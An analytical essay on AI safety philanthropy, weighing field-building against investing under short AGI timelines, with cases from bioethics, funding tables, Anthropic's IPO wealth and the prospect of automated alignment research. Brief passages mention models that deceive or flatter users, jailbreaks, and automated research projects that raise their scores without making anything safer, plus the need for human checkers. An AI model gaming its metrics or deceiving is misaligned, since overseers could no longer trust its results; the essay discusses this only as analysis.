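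They warn against applying their results to other kinds of research. They expect insiders to have more control over who comes next in fields that need expensive equipment, such as the most capable AI models. AI safety is also fairly insular. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) maps the co-authors of 6,442 papers on AI safety and on AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination, and finds that 83 per cent of collaborations stay within one field. If the fields were equally large and people chose co-authors at random, about half would. But most pairs of neighbouring fields would probably show some gap of this kind, so the figure alone doesn't show that anyone is keeping outsiders out.

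### What early funders did elsewhere

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked for precedents on behalf of Open Philanthropy. His cases show some of the ways early money can set a field's course, but they can't show how often it does, because most are quick impressions and he chose them partly for their resemblance to AI safety.

Bioethics is the case he studied most closely. From the late 1960s through the 1970s, the Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations and other funders spent an estimated $10–20 million on it. The money helped start two research centres, one of which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Its early staff wrote a leading textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, when almost nobody else was writing one. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics.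 By 1984, 84 per cent did, and their students learned the subject largely from the bioethicists.

This was an enormous effect for the money, and the early laws and court rulings that bioethicists influenced still matter. People disagree about whether the effect was good. Early bioethicists were more cautious about new medical techniques than doctors were, and a funder who wanted faster medical progress might regard the effort as a lasting mistake. The funders were also lucky in their timing, because American doctors had largely left the subject alone. In Europe, medical societies kept their authority over it, and bioethicists had much less influence.

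Philanthropists kept cryonics (freezing people in the hope that future medicine can revive them) and molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom with tiny machines) going for decades, but both fields stayed small. Their advocates courted the public before doing much technical work and were dismissive of the cryobiologists and chemists who might have joined them, and those scientists then shut them out. Muehlhauser is very unsure how much this mattered, since both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful. If it did matter, seeking publicity early did as much lasting harm as a wrong theory could have.

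The conservative legal movement in the United States made a bad start and recovered. Its first public-interest law firms each covered a region and depended on local businesses, which abandoned conservative principles whenever government intervention suited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for one of the movement's funders, criticising almost everything the funder had paid for. Several foundations withdrew their money from the activities he criticised, and by the 1990s they had moved it to organisations that worked as he recommended. Two new firms, founded in 1989 and 1991, brought important cases to the Supreme Court and won some of them, a record none of the first firms had come close to. The early mistake lost the movement millions of dollars and many years, but it was reversible, mainly because the funders were willing to hear that they had been wrong.

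### Has AI safety drifted towards easy problems?

John Wentworth, who works on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), thinks his field has already gone wrong. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares it to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He explains the drift with two imaginary newcomers:

- Alice works on getting an AI to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the evidence humans can see. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance.
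- Bob works on having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge. After a few months he has some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

If this happens many times, most of the field ends up working on Bob's kind of problem, even if every funder acted sensibly on the information she had. Wentworth concedes that the same thing would happen if the easy problems were the right ones, so his story shows how a field could drift but doesn't show that AI safety has. He assumes that it has, and refers readers who doubt it to other essays.

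He mostly blames recruitment. He thinks student groups in effective altruism brought in fairly ordinary science undergraduates, who look at the hardest problems and can't see where to begin. He would rather recruit people with the skills of a physics postdoc and have them form a community largely separate from the present one. This is partly the same worry about weaker recruits, but the effect lasts longer because the people whom early money brings in determine which problems the field can attempt.

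One later reviewer of the essay replied that much of what Wentworth criticises is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. The reviewer also cited Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor, but a few people still do good work. A second reviewer found the account of the drift insightful, but thought researchers with good taste could do great work by following their curiosity.

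*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the opposite criticism. It argues that mathematical proofs are unlikely to help much, because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments. A funder who thinks the field is on the wrong course still has to decide which of these critics to believe.

The table adds up the entries in two 2025 sources to show where technical work was going. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists organisations, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts the year's papers and posts by research agenda.

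| Area | Staff | Papers and posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 122 | 202 |
| Evaluations (testing what models can and will do) | 100 | 183 |
| Theory | 12 | 65 |
| All areas | about 600 | about 770 |

(The staff figures put each organisation in a single category, so all 40 of Anthropic's people count under interpretability. The papers and posts leave out separate lists for the AI companies.)

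Only eight of these people work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems that was MIRI's speciality. Agent foundations is one of the field's oldest technical directions, and the money that went into it did not fix it in place. Today's main directions are recent. All three evaluation groups on the list started in 2023, and six of the ten interpretability groups started in 2024.

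That is evidence against lock-in by the earliest funders, but it is compatible with Wentworth's complaint, since he would expect measurable work to displace theory. The website of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values and only six that address an AI's reasons to resist correction. The counts probably exaggerate the pattern, since Arb's reviewers admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems". A reader also found three invented titles in one entry, although the links beside them were correct.

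Published research in general leans towards what people can measure. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and counted 2,182 on AI safety, 94 per cent of which relied on automated metrics. Silva objects to a different early choice, the definition of safety as the prevention of catastrophe, which now shapes what companies test for and what researchers can get funded. Only eight of the safety papers mention race, partly because the models had to assign each paper one main subject and were instructed to place discrimination under ethics.

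Donors may no longer have much influence over the field's direction. Arb's reviewers guess that more than 500 people at AI companies work on adjusting models' behaviour after their main training. That is close to McAleese's total for all technical safety work, and the companies pay these people themselves.

### Did concern about AI help to start the race?

The most serious charge against early AI safety spending is that it helped start or staff the companies now racing to build AGI. In Silva's version, which draws on Gebru and Torres, people who expected AI to bring either utopia or extinction took the danger as a reason to build it first.

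This is partly true. Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where several had worked on safety. Some staff also came through recruitment, including the workshop participant who left for OpenAI and the few MATS alumni working on capabilities.

The companies reply that others will build AGI whether or not they do. OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that developers who take the risks seriously should be among the leaders, and Anthropic adds that much safety research needs access to the most capable models. The companies may well be sincere, but this is also the safety argument that best suits a company that wants to race. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who consults two safety thinkers, one who believes that racing is incompatible with safety and one whose view can just about accommodate it. The company adopts the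 second view as its policy.

It is hard to say what would have happened without the early concern. Google was investing heavily in AI before OpenAI existed, and many of the same engineers would probably have built similar systems there or elsewhere. OpenAI later raised far more from investors than any donor gave it. But early donors and recruits may have started the race a few years sooner, which would be a large loss for a field that worries about running out of time. The companies also employ many safety researchers, a benefit to weigh against that loss.

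Harm can matter even if it is rare. Suppose a programme recruits 100 people, of whom 95 make AI safer and five speed it up. If each of the five does as much harm as 19 safety researchers do good, the programme has achieved nothing. That would be a lot of harm for an ordinary engineer, but perhaps not for the founder of a leading company. Interviewing the first employees of leading AI companies about why they joined, and what they would have done otherwise, would narrow the range of estimates more than further argument about motives.

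### Recruits who don't follow

A funder who discovers that she chose the wrong direction can redirect her money at once, but not the people she has recruited. Carey gives this as the second reason in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*. Effective altruists had told recruits that their job was to help answer a question, not to adopt a fixed ideology. Yet when the movement's leaders changed their priorities, members complained that the movement no longer represented them.

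The commenter AGB replied that the chance of changing one's mind is a reason to recruit. In AGB's example, someone in 2015 can spend a year either working on cause P or recruiting people who will do two years of work in total. By 2020 she has decided that cause Q is ten times better, but only a quarter of her recruits follow her to it. Her year of recruiting has still produced half a year of work on Q, which is worth five years on P. Recruiting was therefore five times as valuable as direct work, though she had expected it to be only twice as valuable.

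AGB left out the recruits who stay with P, and counting them raises the figure to 6.5. Carey said the reply had changed his view a lot, but he still thought recruiting was a poor way to deal with uncertainty. He wrote that people who join because of one cause rarely switch to another, and that recruiters harden their own views and use up time they could have spent thinking.

AGB compared recruiting with direct work. A donor can also invest her money and later spend it on whichever research direction she then favours. The table adds this option, assuming that the money for one year's work grows at 7 per cent a year for five years and that work costs the same in 2020. All figures are in years of work on P.

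| How much better Q is | Work on P in 2015 | Recruit, and a quarter follow | Invest, then fund Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No better | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Twice as good | 1 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Ten times as good | 1 | 6.5 | 14 |

AGB is right that recruiting beats direct work, but investing beats both once Q is more than about 1.7 times as good as P. In the last row, about two-thirds of the recruits would have to follow for recruiting to match investing. The first two rows are likely to be closer to the truth for AI safety researchers, because they probably find it easier to change topics within the field than to move to an unrelated cause, and switching topics rarely makes their work ten times as valuable. A funder who expects to change her mind a lot should care more about how willing a programme's recruits are to change course than about how many there are.

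### Keeping directions open

Muehlhauser takes some advice from Steven Teles's history of the conservative legal movement. Teles found that change came mainly from new organisations and that old ones followed much later, if at all. Successful funders made many different bets and moved their money as they learned. They also accepted goals that were hard to measure and relied on their own judgement of the people they backed.

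A funder of that kind might have kept Alice on her hard problem. But the conservative funders got much of their information from people they already trusted, and an AI safety funder who does the same may hear little from anyone who thinks her favourite agenda is mistaken. She could pay a few critics to review her grants, as Horowitz did, and publish what they find. This would cost little, though it could embarrass her and the people she funds.

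Splitting money among several research directions can halve the useful research a funder expects to get, or increase it, depending on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose a funder has $10 million and five possible directions, only one of which will turn out to matter. She gives her favourite a 40 per cent chance and each of the others 15 per cent. If useful research rises in proportion to spending, putting everything on the favourite buys $4 million worth on average, while an equal split buys $2 million worth. But Cook and Corlouer guessed that returns in AI safety research diminish sharply, with ten times the money buying about twice as much. In that case, the equal split does about 50 per cent better. In a small field, where each direction has only a few good people to fund, she can probably spread her money quite widely without losing much useful research.

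Wentworth's separate community would protect a minority direction from the majority's tastes. But it would also duplicate training and conferences, and a tight-knit group may be harder for outsiders to join. Shorter grants let a funder stop funding a failing direction sooner, but they also give researchers less time to show results, which pushes more of them towards Bob's kind of problem.

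## How do short timelines and rising AI investments change the comparison?

Effective altruists say that someone who expects AGI within a few years has "short timelines". If AGI arrives that soon, field-building has to produce results before then. An early arrival affects the comparison between field-building and investing in two opposite ways.

Short timelines favour spending early because advanced AI could arrive while the field is still growing fast, which is when Tomasik found a head start to be worth most. But they also leave recruits little time to bring in others, and AI may arrive before those recruits have finished training.

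Both effects appear in the first section's formula. Suppose a dollar of field-building adds a dollar's worth of people (k = 1), who need two years to train. Their resources then grow by 15 per cent a year until the end of year 10 and stay flat after that, while invested capital grows by 7 per cent a year throughout. Field-building is behind for almost four years, ahead until about 16 and a half years have passed, and behind again after that. With these inputs, field-building would be worth less than invested capital if AGI arrived in either three or twenty years.

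### Three years instead of ten

The table shows how large k has to be for field-building to match the market. The first row uses the original inputs, and each other row changes one of them.

| Inputs | k needed if AGI is 3 years away | k needed if AGI is 10 years away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r = 7%, g = 15%, L = 2 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| Same, but g = 40% | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Same, but g = 0% | 1.23 | 1.97 |
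| Same, but L = 1 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Same, but L = 4 | no k is enough | 0.85 |

If AGI is three years away, field-building has to add slightly more than it costs.

The growth rate also matters much less when timelines are short. Raising g from 0 to 40 per cent makes the required k about 15 times smaller over ten years, but less than a third smaller over three. A funder who expects AGI in three years can therefore mostly ignore whether recruitment compounds. She needs programmes that add people quickly and at a low cost per person.

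The formula slightly favors investing because it counts money on the last day as being as useful as people already at work. If turning money into research takes a year, the investor has to sell her shares after two years, and the required k falls from 1.07 to about 1.00.

### How quickly does a recruit become useful?

There is little hard evidence on L. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a reader asked whether short timelines were a reason to prefer direct work. The reply was that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved, so most capacity-building programmes still look very good on very short timelines. The exception was work with much younger people, such as high school students.

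That is one person's impression, and quick successes are easier to notice than slow ones. The delay also depends on which spending it is measured from. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research got his copy of *Superintelligence* seven years before his grant for AI safety work, so someone who paid for the book waited much longer for results than someone who paid for the grant. Courses and fellowships take only weeks or months, but graduates then have to find jobs, and few of the field's openings suit people early in their careers.

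An average L can also be misleading when the deadline is close. Suppose half of a programme's recruits become useful after one year and the other half after four, for an average L of two and a half years. If AGI comes in three years, the slower half contributes nothing, and the k needed is 1.85. If everyone took exactly two and a half years, it would be 1.14. If AGI comes in ten years, the spread around the average hardly matters. On short timelines, a funder should therefore look for people who are nearly ready, such as experienced engineers, managers and civil servants.

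A near deadline also raises the cost of each year of work, because the cost of adding a researcher is spread over fewer years. The estimate for AI Safety Camp was $37,900 per additional researcher, spread over an assumed ten-year career. The last column includes the same adjustment as before for researchers who would have entered the field anyway.

| Years of work before AGI | Recruitment cost per year of work | If only a quarter are additional |
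| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $3,800 | $15,200 |
| 2 | $19,000 | $76,000 |
| 1 | $37,900 | $152,000 |

Supporting a researcher costs about $80,000 a year. In the worst case here, recruiting her costs nearly twice as much as paying her, and a donor would do better to fund an equally good researcher who is already trained and lacks funding.

### When forecasters expect AGI

Current forecasts differ by more than twenty years. In July 2026, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system", which has a stricter test, in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Its definition of AGI is much stricter than either Metaculus test, requiring a system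 to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that its median expert is probably underestimating progress. From late 2026, the Metaculus dates leave a funder about two or six years. In two years, a recruit with L = 2 would barely have finished training, while at six years the k needed is 0.86.

If a funder considers timelines of three and ten years equally likely, and values a dollar's worth of resources equally in either case, the required k is 0.76. This is closer to the ten-year figure because most of the growth happens in the ten-year case.

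Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, decides how fast to spend his own donor-advised fund (an account for money already set aside for charity) by averaging over the dates when money might stop mattering. If he knew this would happen in five years, he would give 20 per cent of his starting wealth each year, and if in ten years, 10 per cent. Someone who thought the two dates equally likely would put half the fund on each plan, giving 15 per cent a year for five years and 5 per cent a year after that. Using a median of seven years and a wide spread of possible dates, he gets about 20 per cent in the first year and less in later years. He leaves out investment returns and assumes the case for giving early is about as strong as the case for waiting to learn more, so his result can't be used to decide between them.

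Precise dates may not matter much for spending. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) used his and Corlouer's model to compare a funder whose median AI timeline was 2027 with one whose median was 2039. Switching from the plan suited to the wrong date to the one suited to the right date raised the discounted chance of success by roughly 20 to 40 per cent in relative terms. His summary and detailed results are inconsistent about which mistake is worse. Shifting less than 10 percentage points of probability from one date to the other made almost no difference.

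### A donor who holds AI shares

These calculations all assume that invested money earns 7 per cent. A donor who holds fast-rising AI shares may hope for much more. At r = 40 per cent, the k needed is about 2.4 if AGI is three years away and 9.5 if it is ten years away. Even the most favourable estimate for AI Safety Camp, 5.3, is well below the ten-year requirement.

A commenter on Dickens's post gave an argument for a return of that size. If AI, robotics and semiconductors grow from about 3 per cent of the world's capital today to nearly all of it in a decade, an investor in those industries would make about 30 times her money, or 40 per cent a year. The commenter thought 50 to 100 per cent was reasonable, given the record of hedge funds that bet on AI.

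Dickens replied that a fund's good returns over the last few years are a poor reason to expect more. Other investors can see the same record, so they should already have bid the price up. He cited research finding that shares that do especially well over three to five years tend to do worse than the market afterwards. He accepted that AI shares might be a good investment, but wanted a reason to think the market was still undervaluing them.

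The commenter's argument also has a gap, because an industry can come to dominate the world's capital partly by selling new shares, and existing owners don't earn that part of the growth. In Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026, for example, the company itself sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares on offer, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

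Anthropic also shows how high past returns have been and how hard they would be to repeat. It was worth around $20 billion in 2024, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, and about $1.5 trillion when it joined the stock market. Growing 40 per cent a year for another ten years would take it to $43 trillion, more than the American economy produces in a year. The shares fell 21 per cent from $111.50 at the opening on their first day to $87.64 at the close on their third, so a donor who had counted on 40 per cent a year would already have been far behind.

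### Who holds the money, and when can they give it?

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes what Anthropic, its staff and its founders have promised to charity. The table shows where those promises stood on 23 November 2026.

| Source | Approximate value | What holds it up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable for giving it away |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | $70 billion | Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days |
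| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at the debut price | Not legally binding, and up to a year before they can sell everything |

The first two sources fell in value by about $12 billion in a few days, from about $156 billion at $95 a share to $144 billion at $87.64.

Other large donors to AI safety also hold AI shares. Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally.

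It is unclear how much of Anthropic's wealth will reach AI safety. The company's early commitments include $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area, $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers at non-profits to help them use AI. The founders haven't decided who will receive their money. If a tenth of the $144 billion went to AI safety, that would still be eight times what the main funders expect to give the field in 2026.

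If AGI is three years away, a founder who can't sell until November 2027 will have only two years left when she can start spending. Recruits who take two years to train would then be ready only as AGI arrived. If the field needs trained people sooner, donors with cash today have to pay for their training.

### When every donor owns the same shares

The high thresholds for AI shares are based on the assumption that a dollar will buy as much safety work later as it does now. Manifund argues that it won't, because the donors who take AI most seriously already own AI shares. In its example, a donor with $1 billion could provide half of this year's giving. If she waits until her investment has grown tenfold, $100 billion a year of other donors' money will have grown tenfold as well, and her $10 billion will be about 1 per cent of the total.

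How much this matters depends on how fast returns diminish as the field's spending grows. If a donor's impact is her share of all the money, as Manifund assumes, and everyone's money grows at the same rate, she gains nothing by waiting. Under Cook and Corlouer's guess about diminishing returns to research, she gains something, but a 40 per cent financial return buys only about 10.6 per cent more research.

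| What happens to an invested dollar | k needed, 3 years | k needed, 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earns 7%, and work costs the same later | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| Earns 40%, and work costs the same later | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| Earns 40%, but all AI safety spending grows by 40% a year, with Cook and Corlouer's diminishing returns | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| Earns 40%, but so does everyone else's money, and only her share counts | 0.87 | 0.33 |

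Rising AI shares therefore give a donor a much better reason to wait if no other donors hold them than if many do. In the third row, the ten-year threshold is only modestly higher for a donor with an AI fortune than for an ordinary investor. But the calculation depends on the other donors spending on AI safety, and most of Anthropic's promised billions have no fixed date or recipient.

Some organisations may also refuse the new money. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, told Transformer for *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that it takes nothing from AI companies or their executives, and has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Groups like METR could therefore remain short of funding they can accept, even during a boom. A donor who wants to support them later has reason to be cautious about moving her savings into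 AI shares, because critics could then question her independence too.

### Will AI systems do the recruits' work?

A researcher who takes two years to train is a poor investment if an AI system can do her job when she finishes. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, provides the most direct evidence that AI systems might be able to do such work. In the study, AI agents had to invent training methods and data to reduce ten known problems in a model, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Their best methods significantly reduced these problems while largely preserving the model's general ability. The methods also worked on a test the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations,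 and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also started some agents with human ideas, and those agents did no better. The researchers suggest that current automated researchers may not need guidance from experienced people. That would make programmes that train people for such work less valuable, but the finding applies only to problems that public benchmarks can already measure. To create those benchmarks, people first had to notice that models deceive and flatter users, decide that this mattered and build a test for it.

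In Wentworth's terms, the agents did Bob's kind of work rather than Alice's. But most of the field may do Bob's kind of work too, judging by how many of the papers Silva counted relied on automated metrics. The recruits who are easiest for programmes to train and assess are the ones AI could replace soonest.

OpenAI's September 2026 post "Research acceleration" sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Someone who starts training in December 2026 has 15 months until then. If she needs a year to become useful, she gets three months of work before the target date, and if she needs two years, she gets none. But the date is a target rather than a forecast, and OpenAI has commercial reasons to sound close to reaching it. A system that speeds up AI research could also be much less useful for judging whether a safety plan makes sense.

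Judgement still seems to be a weakness of AI agents. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?", gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents handled all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In "There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety", a personal essay, a member of Apollo Research reports that models which were impressive at programming had poor ideas in the areas of safety he or she knew well, and seemed to settle for any answer rather than look for a good one. Two case studies and one person's experience can't show how long this weakness will last. The essay's author expects rapid progress once developers train models on such tasks, but adds that good training tasks are hard to find because whoever grades the answers needs to understand the subject.

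### Save for AI labour, or train people to direct it?

If AI can replace recruits completely, the case for saving is very strong. Let the price of a given amount of AI research halve every year. A dollar that earns 7 per cent then buys 9.8 times as much after three years, and field-building would need a k of about 8.5 to match it. (The halving is invented, but AI labour could plausibly get cheaper that fast.)

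MacAskill and Davidson argue on Forethought's podcast that most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve AI, rather than before it. They think a philanthropist who takes AI seriously could plausibly expect to make 10 to 100 times her money, and that money could still be useful after AGI. In their view, a donor who adapts faster than large institutions might find extraordinary bargains during the intelligence explosion, and could direct AI researchers to work on biological defence, information security or interpretability.

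They also discuss the risk that donors' values will change while they save. One remedy is for a donor to give her money irrevocably to an independent foundation whose constitution fixes its aims. The Anthropic founders, by contrast, can withdraw their pledges.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom a commenter quotes under Manifund's reply, thinks waiting is badly mistaken. He argues that by the time the investment has paid off, either people will have died or lost control, or things will be going well and funding will be abundant. In both cases, it will be too late for the money to change the outcome. Manifund adds that giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds a lot like letting AI take over.

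Part of this disagreement is about what the money is for. Carol N, who posted Manifund's reply, explains that MacAskill thinks some futures in which humanity survives are far better than others, so steering toward the better ones may be worth more than preventing extinction. A donor who agrees can expect good uses for her money after AGI arrives, while one who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe has to act before it happens.

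MacAskill's view allows for field-building. He distinguishes between ordinary donations, investing to give later, and spending now on whatever will let a donor give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. He thinks the last often looks best. He also worries that his case for waiting could fail if philanthropy needs years of sequential real-world learning that no amount of AI labour can shorten.

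Funders who are expanding now give much the same reason. Coefficient Giving says organisations need calendar time to grow, and that it wants to build a larger field now so that later money is well spent. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes preparations for even faster growth in 2027 and 2028. *we need unhobbled donors* argues that today's grants will determine which projects the large new funders later expand, so starting projects matters more than enlarging existing ones.

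Even a plan to buy AI labour on a huge scale needs trained people. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* proposes that a funder should start small and increase the grant quickly if the results keep improving:

| Stage | Computing and other costs of the automated work | Staff and overheads | Staff and overheads as a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show that it could scale | $3 million | $2 million | 40% |
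| Expand | $10 million | $4 million | 29% |
| Full scale | $100 million | $8 million | 7% |

The share spent on staff and overheads falls steeply, but the amount still quadruples. The third stage might begin as little as a few months after the second, which is too short a time to train anyone from scratch, so the people running the largest grants would have to be in the field already.

They would also have to check the results. The essay concedes that an automated project may learn to improve its score without making anything safer, and proposes that funders stop such a project, but someone would have to notice the problem first. Suppose each piece of automated research costs $1,000 in computing and one person can check 50 pieces a year. A field of 1,000 checkers could then use $50 million of computing a year, and using $1 billion would take 20,000 checkers. If AI systems could reliably do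 nine-tenths of the checking, 2,000 people would be enough. If AI systems could do all of it, no human checkers would be needed, but people would first have to establish that the systems could be trusted to do it.

Cheaper AI labour makes each trained person more valuable as long as people do some of the checking, because each person can use more of that labour. Once AI systems can do all the checking, trained people add nothing. A funder who is unsure whether cheaper AI labour or fully automated checking will come first has a reason to train some people now and keep some money for computing.

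The shortage of people is already visible in grantmaking. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff at Coefficient Giving write that they put more effort into identifying missing projects and finding people to run them as their timelines shortened. This takes far more staff time per dollar granted than judging applications, and they closed an open call for proposals to free up time for it.

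The field-building team behind *The case for AI safety capacity building work* has 11 staff, who gave away about $14 million each in 2025. If one more good grantmaker made $14 million go 5 per cent further each year, she would add about $700,000 a year. After subtracting $300,000 a year for her pay and other costs, two years of her work would be worth $800,000. If finding and training her had cost $200,000, each dollar spent on that would have returned four, more than an investment growing at 40 per cent a year would return over three years. The 5 per cent and the costs are guesses. But those 11 people are a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers, so there are only about 33 in all. Even if that number doubled, there would be room for only a few dozen such recruits, far fewer than the people now training as research fellows.
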